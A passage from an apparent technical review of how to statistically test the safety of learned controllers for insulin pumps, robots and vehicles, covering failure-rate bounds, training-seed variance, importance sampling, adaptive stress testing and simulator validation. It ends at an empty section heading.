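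The study's baselines show how little the test could detect. One baseline, a PID controller with the settings that Fox and colleagues had published for each patient, also completed all 600 rollouts, although PID had failed in about 0.12% of rollouts in the 2020 test. At that rate, there is a 48% chance of seeing no failures in 600 rollouts. The later study even used a less extreme failure threshold, 10 mg/dL instead of 5, which should count more rollouts as failures.

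A better argument for the learned controller is that glucose stayed between 50 and 400 mg/dL in every rollout. If failures were the extreme end of ordinary variation, we would expect some rollouts to come close to failing. The range doesn't rule out failures with a separate, rare cause, such as an unusual sequence of meals that the controller handles badly.

### An acceptance test for closed programs

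*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) turns the Clopper–Pearson bound into an acceptance test for a buyer who can send observations to a learned controller and receive actions, but cannot inspect its network or training. The buyer chooses a maximum failure rate, runs the controller many times, and accepts it only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than that maximum.

A rollout counts as a failure if the controller doesn't complete the task or its safety violations exceed a set limit. Counting both prevents a controller from passing by ending every rollout before it can do harm.

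One study tested four training methods on three simulated robots: a four-legged robot with a speed limit, and a point-shaped robot and a car that had to reach a goal without hitting hazards. It used 10,000 rollouts for each controller and noise setting, and allowed a maximum failure rate of 5% at a 90% confidence level. With accurate sensors, only two of the twelve controllers passed.

One car controller failed in 4.60% of rollouts but was rejected because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.10%, which was over the limit. The bound was this high partly because the team tested each controller under nine combinations of sensor and action noise. Nine tests give a bad controller nine chances to pass by luck, so the team divided the permitted 10% error probability by nine. Without this correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed.

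The point-shaped robot's best controller passed with accurate sensors but failed clearly under random sensor noise. Here the noise is scaled to the range of each reading:

| Sensor noise | Missed the goal (%) | Exceeded the safety budget (%) | Either (%) | Upper bound (%) | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 2.09 | 2.87 | 3.28 | yes |
| 5% | 30.95 | 11.20 | 38.89 | 40.01 | no |
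| 10% | 62.01 | 15.16 | 67.39 | 68.46 | no |

Adding 10% noise to the actions alone barely changed the failure rate (2.96%), so errors in the controller's observations were far more damaging than errors in how the robot carried out its commands. Most of the added failures were missed goals, so the third column is the relevant one for readers interested only in physical harm.

The adversarial results from GS and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this table. With bounded adversarial errors of up to 6% in the observations, the same controller failed in only 2.86% of rollouts. A real worst-case error should do at least as much damage as random noise of similar size. Either the attack was weak or the two kinds of error were on different scales, so a pass in the adversarial test is poor evidence of robustness.

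Under the framework, certifying a 5% limit on the failure rate at 90% confidence takes 45 rollouts if none fail, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail. The number grows because a hundred failures in 2,275 rollouts is an observed rate of 4.4%, and it takes many rollouts to show that the true rate is below 5% when the observed rate is so close to it.

GS and colleagues suggest starting with few rollouts and adding more only while certification still looks feasible. This saves computation, but it weakens the guarantee unless the tester corrects for each look at the results. For example, a controller with a true failure rate of 5% has a 10% chance of passing a test that requires 45 rollouts with no failures. If the tester continues to 77 rollouts and accepts one failure, then to 105 and accepts two, the controller's total chance of passing rises to about 18%. To avoid this, the tester can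 fix the number of rollouts in advance or divide the permitted error among the planned looks.

The experiments used noise instead of lasting faults such as bias, drift or a stuck sensor, and they ran only in simulation. Each controller came from a single training seed. One seed is enough for a buyer deciding whether one delivered controller is acceptable, but it does not show which training method is safer.

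### One good controller says little about the next

Using many evaluation seeds cannot make up for using only one training seed. Suppose one training run in ten produces a controller that fails in 5% of rollouts, and the other nine produce controllers that never fail. The average failure rate is then 0.5%. A developer who trains one controller and runs it 10,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failures and reporting an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the controller tested, but the average failure rate for the training method is about 17 times higher.

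Here is how 9,000 rollouts would perform in this example if the developer spread them over different numbers of training runs.

| Training runs × rollouts of each | Chance of having no bad controller (%) | Standard error of the average failure rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 9,000 | 90 | 1.50 |
| 3 × 3,000 | 73 | 0.87 |
| 10 × 900 | 35 | 0.48 |
| 90 × 100 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The formula for a clean record also applies to training runs. Three good controllers in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that at most 63% of training runs go wrong, and ten show that at most 26% do. If one in ten training runs produces a bad controller, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

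Most studies do few training runs because each one takes a long time. In the 2022 insulin study, training a controller for one patient took seven to ten days on a mid-range computer, although the team could train four to eight controllers at once.

Whether variation between training runs matters depends on how the controller will be deployed. If a manufacturer freezes one network and installs it in every device, it needs many rollouts of that network. If it trains a new controller for each patient, as both insulin studies did, it needs to know how often training goes wrong, because each patient's controller comes from a separate training run.

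### Patients and fault conditions need numbers too

If a controller works for all 30 randomly chosen virtual patients, a tester can be 95% confident only that it would fail for fewer than 9.5% of patients. According to a review cited in the 2022 study, only 3 of 23 reinforcement-learning proposals tested on virtual patients used more than 30, and 10 used just one.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated these sources of chance in a small simulated world. An agent had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball on a map of which it could see only a part. Reveron-Fonseca trained two kinds of network from 30 seeds each, tested every one on 64 maps, and repeated the tests with new evaluation seeds. With S training seeds, M maps and R evaluations per map, the variance of the average success rate is:

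```
variance =  seed variance / S
          + seed-by-map variance / (S × M)
          + evaluation noise / (S × M × R)
          + map variance / M            (only for claims about new maps)
```

The second term is needed because one training run may do well on maps where another does badly. For the network without memory, the four variances were 0.0032, 0.0184, 0.1313 and 0.0911. With 30 seeds, 64 maps and one evaluation of each seed on each map, the 95% margin of error is ±2.7 percentage points for those 64 maps, but ±7.9 for new maps. Even with unlimited training seeds, the margin for new maps could not fall below ±7.4, because only more maps reduce the last term.

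In tests of insulin controllers, patients correspond to maps. Testing the same 30 patients with more meals and more sensor noise cannot show how the controller would treat a patient whose body responds differently.

Each fault condition also needs enough rollouts of its own. The suite proposed earlier has 79,380 rollouts, but only 90 for each of its 882 fault conditions, one per combination of patient and training seed. If every rollout succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.3% for a condition named in advance. The bound would be higher, about 10%, for a claim that covered all 882 conditions at once. The bound on the average failure rate over the suite would be 0.004% if all the rollouts were independent, but they are not, since every controller appears in 882 of them.

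### When failures cluster

Rollouts that share a patient or a controller tend to succeed or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of independent rollouts. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run of a network and computes a tiny standard error by treating each packet as an observation. The student has only one observation, because all the packets share the same network and the same random events. The 90,000 simulated days behind each method in the 2020 insulin test contain about 26 million glucose readings, but they come from 90 trained controllers and 30 patients.

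Krishnamachari recommends identifying which units vary independently and treating each as one data point. If results are nested, a tester can use a clustered bootstrap. For the insulin test, this means drawing 30 patients at random from the original 30, with repeats allowed, and keeping all the rollouts of each patient drawn. The tester then calculates the failure rate, repeats the process 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates.

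If all 20 RL-Trans failures came from one patient, that patient would be missing from 36% of the bootstrap draws and would appear three or more times in about 8%. The interval would then run from 0% to 0.67%, compared with 0.14% to 0.34% for independent rollouts. With no failures, every bootstrap draw gives zero, so the tester still needs the exact bound, applied to patients or controllers instead of rollouts.

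Failures probably clustered in certain patients, since Fox and colleagues report that one virtual adult, number 9, reliably had the highest failure rate across their experiments. The same patient complicates their result on how varying the seed during training affects failures. In normal training, the simulator started every episode with a new seed, so the meals and sensor noise kept changing. For seven difficult patients, the team also trained controllers with a fixed seed. The failure rate was 0.15% with varied seeds and 2.05% with a fixed seed.

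Varying the training data is a sensible precaution, because a controller trained on the same meals every time can adapt to that schedule. But the team attributes most of the difference to adult 9. If all the failures in the second group came from this patient, the patient's failure rate would be about 14%, and there would be no evidence of a benefit in the other six patients. A benefit is plausible, but its size for patients in general is unknown.

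### Evidence on the number of training seeds

Reveron-Fonseca traces the literature on this problem to a 2018 paper by Henderson and colleagues, which showed that results in deep reinforcement learning can change with the random seed and with details of the code. In the same year, Colas and colleagues calculated how many seeds a comparison needs. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs. The interquartile mean is useful for comparing typical performance but is a poor choice for safety, because it discards the worst quarter of training runs.

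Faster simulators have since made larger studies practical. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained eight methods on eight simulated robot tasks, with 20 seeds for every combination. They then calculated how wide the 95% interval would have been with fewer seeds. As a percentage of the average score, the margin of error was:

| Training seeds | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
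| Margin of error (± %) | 90 | 40 | 22 | 5 to 30, depending on the task |

Adding seeds beyond five helped little on most tasks, and the team settled on ten. On the hardest tasks, the margin of error was still about 30% with 20 seeds because training sometimes failed to produce a useful controller.

Small samples can also make results look more certain than large ones do. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. Agreement among three controllers is therefore weak evidence that training is reliable.

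These margins apply to average rewards and average safety costs. Yes-or-no outcomes need more seeds, as Reveron-Fonseca found. The next table gives the number of training seeds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between the two networks, with one evaluation per run. The outcome in the last column is whether a run "acquired" the task, meaning two successive validation scores reached a set level.

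| True difference (percentage points) | Seeds needed, final success rate | Seeds needed, yes-or-no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 24 |
| 10 | 11 | 93 |
| 5 | 43 | 369 |

Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variation in the verdict. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved versions of 30 networks with new evaluation seeds, the verdict changed for eight of them. With three evaluations per run, detecting a 10-point difference required 46 seeds instead of 93. For the final success rate, it required 9 instead of 11, because most of that variation came from real differences between training runs.

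The same noise affects labels such as "safe" that a tester gives after a short test. A controller that fails in 1% of rollouts has a 37% chance of completing 100 rollouts without a failure. The tester can distinguish such a controller from one that never fails by running more rollouts or by using the minimum value of each rollout.

Running more seeds does not make an unfair comparison fair. In the ball-finding task, the network with memory beat the one without by 25 points, winning on 29 of 30 seeds and tying on the other. Further experiments showed that most of this advantage came from knowing how much time was left. When Reveron-Fonseca gave a clock to a network of similar size without memory, it came within 3.3 points of the network with memory.

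As a rule of thumb, Krishnamachari recommends at least ten seeds, considers 30 comfortable, and advises substantially more for extreme percentiles. Even 30 training seeds are few when failures are catastrophic, because if all 30 controllers are good, up to 9.5% of training runs could still produce bad ones (at 95% confidence).

Many papers omit the numbers needed for such calculations. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers that present learning methods for robot hands and found that only 70 give the number of trials behind a reported rate. One system in the survey attempted four tasks 20 times each and succeeded 12, 13, 10 and 9 times. The 95% confidence interval for 12 successes in 20 attempts is 36% to 81%, which includes all four success rates.

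### Choosing the best of several controllers

A developer who trains several controllers would normally use only the best one. Fox and colleagues tried this by picking the best of three training runs for each patient, based on validation results. The failure rate fell from 0.07% to 0% for RL-Scratch and from 0.22% to 0.13% for RL-Trans.

Choosing among trained controllers is sensible, but the evidence for these gains is weak. The selected controllers account for a third of the original rollouts, or 3,000 per method. With no failures in 3,000 rollouts, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, so the original rate of 0.07% remains possible. RL-Scratch had about six failures among its 90 controllers. If all six came from one controller, even a random choice would have avoided it two times out of three.

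The selected controller's validation result is also too optimistic, just as it is when a developer chooses among versions from one training run. Suppose 20 controllers all have a true failure rate of 1%, and the developer runs each one 100 times. At least one will almost certainly have no failures. For a controller chosen before the test, 100 rollouts without a failure give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. For the best of 20, the bound has to account for the chance that any of the 20 would have no failures by luck, which raises it to about 6%.

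With fresh evaluation seeds, the developer can use the ordinary formula again, because the new rollouts played no part in the choice. But if the developer sees failures in the final test, retrains the controller and repeats the test with the same seeds, the test becomes another round of validation and the formula no longer applies. Reveron-Fonseca guarded against this with a sealed set of 64 new maps. The main analysis was fixed before anyone opened the set, and the software blocks opening it again for a different analysis. The paper discloses that two later, exploratory experiments also used those maps, and it labels those experiments separately.

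A tester of insulin controllers could seal a set of evaluation seeds and fault conditions in the same way. New seeds are very easy to generate in a simulator, so a developer who changes the controller after the final test can draw another set. New virtual patients are harder to obtain. Both insulin studies used the same 30, and if developers adjust a controller design until it works for those 30, they have no unseen patients left to test it on.

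## How are rare failures found when random tests show none?

When a controller fails once in hundreds of thousands of rollouts, adding random seeds reveals its failures slowly. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) simulated a car with a noisy sensor crossing an intersection. In one of four traffic situations, 707 million random runs produced only 1,028 collisions. The random runs for all four situations took three weeks on a computer cluster.

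Testers can save time by choosing conditions in which they expect failures, but then the share of failed runs no longer measures the failure rate. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A single failure proves that a controller can fail, and developers can study it to fix the controller. To estimate a failure rate, testers must also know how often each tested condition occurs in ordinary use.

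### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on dangerous conditions and still estimate the ordinary failure rate. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. With C for the catastrophic-failure indicator:

```
weight:        w(x) = p(x) / q(x)
failure rate ≈ [ w(x₁) × C₁ + ... + w(x_N) × C_N ] / N
```

If the test includes a condition 100 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure under that condition counts as a hundredth of a failure.

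Suppose 1% of an insulin system's sensor faults begin soon after a large mealtime dose. The controller fails in 5% of these cases and never otherwise, so its failure rate is 0.05% per fault. A test with 1,000 random faults has a 61% chance of showing no failure. If the tester instead spends all 1,000 rollouts on faults after meals, about 50 fail, each with a weight of 0.01:

```
50 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.0005 = 0.05%
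```

The standard error is 0.007 percentage points. Random testing would need about 105,000 rollouts for the same precision.

Suppose that in 0.1% of faults the sensor sticks overnight, and that the controller also fails in 80% of those cases. The true failure rate is then 0.13%, but the test never includes an overnight fault. The estimate stays at 0.05% with the same small standard error, so the error can't be detected from the results. Importance sampling is correct on average only if the test can sample every condition in which the controller can fail.

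A common safeguard is to draw some of the tests from ordinary use. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) draws a share α of tests from the suspected region and the rest from the ordinary distribution, so that no weight can exceed 1 / (1 − α). With α at one half, the largest weight is 2. In the insulin example, 1,000 rollouts would contain 0.4 overnight failures on average, each adding 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is now correct on average, but about two thirds of such sets of 1,000 rollouts would contain no overnight failure and would still give an estimate of roughly 0.05%. With 10,000 rollouts per set, fewer than 2% of sets would contain no overnight failure.

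The usual confidence intervals for failure counts don't apply to weighted results. Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper bound that does, where V is the variance of the weighted outcomes, W the largest possible weight and 1 − β the confidence level:

```
upper bound = estimate + √[ 2 × V × ln(2/β) / N ] + 7 × W × ln(2/β) / [ 3 × (N − 1) ]
```

For a test of 1,000 rollouts that missed the overnight failures, the 95% bound is about 1.8%. It covers the true rate, but it is looser than the 0.3% bound from 1,000 random rollouts without a failure. The bound becomes more useful in larger tests. In a cruise-control example, the gap between the bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for the ordinary bound.

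Software can also adjust the sampling distribution by shifting it toward the worst results so far, but this may concentrate tests on some failure regions and miss others. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example in which such a method overlooked one of three failure regions and produced a biased estimate. A distribution that placed more tests far from its center avoided this.

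Weights are easiest to manage when a few numbers describe the whole fault. If the fault has a fixed size, start and duration, the rollout's weight is a single ratio. If the tester changes the noise at every step, the weight is the product of one ratio per step. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 150 steps gives a weight of 1.6 million, so a single rollout can dominate the estimate. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, warn of this problem in tests of learned robot controllers.

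### Learning from weaker controllers

Importance sampling requires some idea of which conditions are likely to cause failure. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues proposed learning this from failures during the controller's training. Their final controller for a simulated humanoid failed about once in 110,000 rollouts, too rarely to reveal a pattern, but versions from earlier in training had failed far more often.

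For each training rollout, the team recorded the starting conditions, the stage of training, the amount of random exploration and whether the controller failed. They discarded the earliest rollouts and trained a neural network on the rest to predict the probability of failure. To find a failure of the final controller, they drew thousands of starting conditions at random and simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the controller failed. The method saves time because a prediction takes almost no time compared with a simulation.

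They tried it on two tasks. In the first, a car had to follow a randomly shaped track without hitting a wall. In the second, the humanoid had to stay standing from a random starting pose.

| Task | Random rollouts | Rollouts with predictor | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
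| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows are medians over five controllers. In the last two, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of attempts. Estimation saves less than search because its tests have to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure it finds. With the time to train the predictor included, finding a failure was 27 times faster in driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

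To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling, testing each starting condition x in proportion to its probability of occurring, p(x), times the square root of its predicted failure probability. A condition with a 25% predicted risk gets five times as many tests as an equally common one with a 1% risk, not 25 times. The square root is the best choice when repeated runs from the same start can end differently.

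Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid controller. In random testing, 36 versions never failed, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. The version the researchers chose with the predictor's help was more than three times as reliable as the one they chose based on random tests.

The method assumes that weak and strong controllers fail in similar places. If the predictor overstates every risk tenfold, the choice of tests doesn't change, because it depends only on relative risks. But if the final controller has a weakness that the weaker controllers lacked, the predictor may steer tests away from it, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests in parallel and using the estimate from those tests if they find several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

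Later evidence for the assumption is mixed. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the method on a learned braking controller. On a road with a patch of different friction, finding a failure took an average of 22,252 rollouts with random testing and 36 with the predictor. However, the predictor's quality varied widely with the training process. The controller did not improve steadily, so its earlier failures were sometimes poor predictors of its later ones. Adding a statistical model of known failures, updated as the search found new ones, reduced the average to 5 rollouts.

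In a simpler version, where only the car's initial speed varied, the averages were 10,738 and 6. Speeds followed a normal distribution with a mean of 38 miles per hour and a standard deviation of 11. If the failures were the fastest approaches, they began at about 79 miles per hour, and a tester could have found them by trying high speeds first. The large difference between the averages on this task is therefore weak evidence for the predictor.

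A related idea is to look for failures in a substitute that is easier to test, such as a simpler simulator. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected the substitute's results with a few tests of the target system and found up to twice as many failures as other methods. The substitute added little in their driving task, where its results had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the target's predicted results in dangerous conditions. It helped more in an image-recognition task, where the correlation was about 0.5. About a fifth of random tests in the driving task failed, so the study doesn't show how well the method finds rare failures. In their longer experiments, He and colleagues retrain their predictor on new rollouts after each controller update so that they don't rely entirely on old failures.

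A tester could apply the 2018 method to the learned insulin controllers of Fox and colleagues. The unselected versions from training failed often enough to provide plenty of examples. But those controllers trained with working sensors, so the tester can't learn from their training records which sensor faults are dangerous. The tester would first have to run saved versions through the fault suite.

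### A second learner that chooses the fault

Another approach is to train a second program by reinforcement learning to make the controller fail. Moradi, Van Acker and Denil (2023), in *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, did this for two standard, hand-designed driving systems: adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead, and automatic emergency braking.

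At each simulation step, the second program chose whether to activate the fault and how large to make it. It replaced the car's speed signal with a false value in cruise control and added noise to a signal in emergency braking. The program's reward rose as the car's safety margin shrank. Moradi and colleagues tried five learning algorithms and three reward formulas, with and without automatic tuning of the algorithms' settings. They gave random fault injection about as much computing time.

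| | Learned search, untuned | Random, about 70,000 runs | Learned search, tuned | Random, about 450,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, cruise control | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Faults found, emergency braking | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Worst violation, cruise control | 118.5 | none | 136.1 | 8.28 |
| Worst violation, emergency braking | 1.34 | none | 1.34 | 1.92 |

The untuned searches took about six hours per system, and the tuned ones took 115 and 156 hours. Tuning didn't increase the number of faults found in cruise control, where the untuned search had already found ten. In emergency braking, random injection found the most severe fault, although according to the abstract the learned search did better on severity.

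The counts don't show how different the faults are. The program's reward favors severe faults over varied ones, so ten faults could all expose the same weakness. The severity figures for cruise control are also hard to interpret. They equal the safe distance minus the actual distance, and the safe distance was at most 50. If the unit is meters, a violation of 118.5 would put the car at least 68 meters past the one it was following. The simulation apparently continued after the cars collided, so larger figures don't necessarily mean worse crashes.

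### Adaptive stress testing

A program that earns its reward only from harm has no reason to prefer likely faults to unlikely ones. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and coworkers developed to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system, changes the goal to finding the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

```
maximize    p(x₁) × p(x₂) × ... × p(x_T)
subject to  the rollout ends in failure
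```

The logarithm of this product is a sum, so the program can receive log p(x) as its reward at each step. It also gets a penalty if the rollout ends safely, and the penalty grows with the distance from failure.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The software uses rules and optimization rather than a learned controller, but the test closely resembles sensor-fault testing. A car cut in front of the simulated truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. For a car 50 meters ahead, the error along the road had a standard deviation of 2 meters.

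The team also tried a diffusion model, a kind of network often used to generate images, to produce noise sequences. They started with 500 random sequences, kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, trained the model on these and used it to generate new ones. Each method had 1,000 training runs before the final test.

| | Random noise | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
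| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision (%) | 0 | 94.6 | 3.1 |
| Average log-probability of the noise | not comparable | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | no collisions | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing found collisions far more efficiently, but the noise it used was much less likely. A gap of about 1,380 in log-probability means it was less likely by a factor with about 600 digits. The reward helps explain this, because the program lost at least 5,000 points for a run without a collision and so scored higher by causing one, even with extremely unlikely noise. In a preliminary trial, lowering this penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 raised the average log-probability from −5,360 to −2,124 and reduced the collision rate from 96% to 72%.

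The program also tended to repeat one pattern of failure, while the diffusion model's failures were more varied. A statistical analysis of 300 of the program's collisions found three groups, and replaying the noise typical of these groups caused collisions in every scenario the team tried. Such patterns help developers find a weakness in the software.

Testers rarely know how many kinds of failure a search has missed. Wang and colleagues could check because they had collected about 1,000 failures by random testing in each traffic situation. In the situation with the rarest failures, their diffusion model caused a collision in 21% of runs, while an older method, which fits a bell curve to the worst results, caused none. But when the other vehicle came from the west, the diffusion model scored only 0.43 out of 1 for coverage of the known failures, compared with 0.24 for the older method.

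### Would these faults ever happen?

Search can find failures that depend on faults no real sensor would produce. In the cruise-control study, the program could replace the speed signal with any value between −3 and 2, while the car's normal speed ranged from 0 to 30 meters per second. If the units were the same, the controller received readings near zero while the car was moving fast. A simple check against the previous reading would catch such a fault, so finding it may not help much in estimating the risk on the road.

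One remedy limits the search to plausible disturbances. Sitorus and colleagues test a ship's collision-avoidance system against other ships steered by a learning program. The program chooses a new waypoint for a ship only after it reaches the last one, and each waypoint has to bring the ship closer to its destination. An earlier version of the method used a single hostile ship and found near-collisions but no collisions, so the new version uses several.

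The limits for sensors can come from the device's specification. Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as the largest error the truck's requirements allow, and argue that any sensor meeting those requirements should be at least as safe as the simulated one. Their argument is reasonable if smaller errors are never more dangerous than larger ones, which isn't true of a controller that rejects only large jumps, like the one in the building study.

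A second remedy is to weight each failure by its likelihood, but this requires a realistic model of faults. Warner and colleagues' formula gives each step its own random error. Under such a model, a constant error of two standard deviations over 100 steps is about 10^65 times less likely than a typical noise sequence, yet one loose mounting could cause it in a real sensor. For lasting faults, p(x) should therefore describe how often a fault starts, how large it is and how long it lasts. Errors in these frequencies carry over to the result. In the insulin example, the estimate from the after-meal test would double if 2% of faults began after a large meal instead of 1%. The tester could correct the estimate by recalculating the weights, without new rollouts.

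Testers can report failures found by search separately from the failure rate, even without reliable frequencies. For the truck, the random test shows a collision rate of at most 0.15% under the assumed noise, at 95% confidence. The 94.6% from adaptive stress testing measures how well the search worked and is not a collision rate. A report on failures found by search should state the limits on the faults, the number of runs including training, and the likelihood of the most likely failure found.

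It should also state which failures a better controller could have prevented. Warner and colleagues found nine collisions with the diffusion model. Avoiding four of them would have required harder braking than the truck could do, and they attributed the other five to the planning software. In an insulin test, running an oracle controller and a PID controller on the same searched faults would help to separate preventable failures from unavoidable ones.

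A search that finds no failures does not give an upper bound on the failure rate, because the formula for calculating that bound from tests without failures assumes the tests were random. Moradi and colleagues caution that their method may miss faults. Repairing the failures that a search finds also does not guarantee that no others remain. One of the five humanoid controllers in the 2018 study no longer fell from any of the starting poses that had caused falls in training, but it still fell from others.

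## How far can a simulator's verdict be trusted?

Three things determine whether a failure rate measured in simulation, or a failure found by searching the simulator, also holds for a real patient, car or robot. The program has to solve its equations correctly, which engineers check by verification. The equations have to describe the real system well enough for the decision at hand, which engineers check by validation. The injected faults have to resemble those of real sensors. A program can solve the wrong equations correctly, so meeting one of these conditions is not evidence of meeting the others.

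### Solving the equations correctly

Most simulators advance in small time steps, and steps that are too long give wrong answers. Suppose insulin leaves the tissue under the skin at a rate proportional to the amount still there, with a time constant of 50 minutes. In the exact solution, 36.8% of the dose remains after 50 minutes. The simplest numerical method gives 34.9% with five-minute steps and 36.4% with one-minute steps. A tester who doesn't know the exact solution can halve the step and rerun the suite. If the failure rate changes noticeably, the step was too long.

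Developers test a controller's code function by function. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* points out that these tests are not enough to show whether the whole algorithm is safe, because safety depends on how the algorithm interacts with a patient's metabolism. Closed-loop simulation tests that interaction, but its results are reliable only if someone has verified the simulator.

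Even a correct simulator can give different results on repeated runs of the same test. Hiratsuka and colleagues ran their learned driving system twice through the same 150 scenes, with and without a filter that makes the network focus on selected parts of the camera image.

| | No filter, run 1 | No filter, run 2 | Filter, run 1 | Filter, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 1) | 0.476 | 0.481 | 0.499 | 0.534 |
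| Scenes with an at-fault collision | 42 | 41 | 35 | 33 |
| Scenes where the car left the road | 25 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Scenes where it left the recorded corridor | 8 | 15 | 12 | 8 |

Without the filter, the average score barely changed, but the number of corridor exits nearly doubled. With the filter, the score rose by 0.035 between two runs of the same system, almost as much as the 0.038 the filter seemed to add. The 95% interval for the filter's effect is −0.018 to +0.093, so the filter may have had no effect.

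The two runs used different graphics hardware, and the network draws random noise for each plan, so their effects can't be separated. A tester could separate them by repeating the scenes with fixed seeds on one machine and then on another.

Repeatability matters especially for paired runs, because evaluators attribute every difference between the two rollouts to the fault. If 20 of 150 outcomes change when a fault-free test is repeated, 25 changes under a fault are weak evidence that the fault had an effect.

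### What the US regulator accepted

Most insulin studies rely on the UVA/Padova simulator or a copy of it. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first accepted the simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the accepted use as preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, including artificial pancreas systems, new insulins and glucose sensors.

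"Preclinical" means before tests in people. The acceptance lets a developer go from simulation to a human trial without testing on animals first. The human trial is still required, and the acceptance doesn't establish how often a controller would fail in home use.

The simulator has also changed since 2008. In the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner, because the virtual patients' sensitivity to insulin did not vary over the day. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that the 2017 version added this variation and a model of sensor error. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used commercial version 3.2, which still lacks the variation, and warns that this can limit how simulations with several meals are interpreted. In such a version, a sensor failure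 at 3 a.m. differs from one at 3 p.m. only because of meals and earlier insulin doses.

Many researchers instead use an open-source copy in Python. Lee and colleagues chose it because the commercial version requires every algorithm to run inside Simulink, a graphical simulation program. That is a sensible reason, but the FDA's acceptance of the original does not show that the copy behaves the same way. Huang and colleagues blur this distinction when they test a learned controller on the copy, cite the FDA's approval of the original, and credit the simulator with "extremely high clinical relevance and reliability". A tester could check the copy by giving the same virtual patient the same meals and doses in both programs and comparing the glucose curves.

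### Why a match at 120 says little about 5

Models that agree perfectly at ordinary glucose levels can disagree about a fatal overdose. Here are two invented models, where G is glucose in mg/dL, k is the rate at which the body removes it, which insulin raises, and the last term is the liver's output per minute:

```
model A:  dG/dt = −k × G + 1.2
model B:  the same, but below 60 mg/dL the liver adds 0.05 × (60 − G)
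```

Glucose settles where removal and output balance:

| Removal rate k (per minute) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A settles at (mg/dL) | 120 | 60 | 40 | 4.8 |
| Model B settles at (mg/dL) | 120 | 60 | 52.5 | 14 |

Data from above 60 mg/dL cannot distinguish the two models, no matter how much is collected. Yet by the 5 mg/dL threshold of Fox and colleagues, the overdose in the last column is a catastrophic failure in model A but not in model B.

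Almost no data exist for the bottom of the glucose range. Nobody can ethically lower a volunteer's glucose to 5 mg/dL, and monitors of the kind used in these tests report nothing below 40 mg/dL. In 2013 the simulator's developers revised its behavior at low glucose so that the body's insulin-driven use of glucose increases when glucose falls below a certain level. Failure rates from before and after such a revision could differ even if the controller and the normal-range results stayed the same. For these reasons, and because virtual patients never eat sugar when they feel unwell, a failure rate at 5 mg/dL is mostly extrapolation. A rate at 54 mg/dL is better supported because real patients do reach that level.

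### What the regulator asks for now

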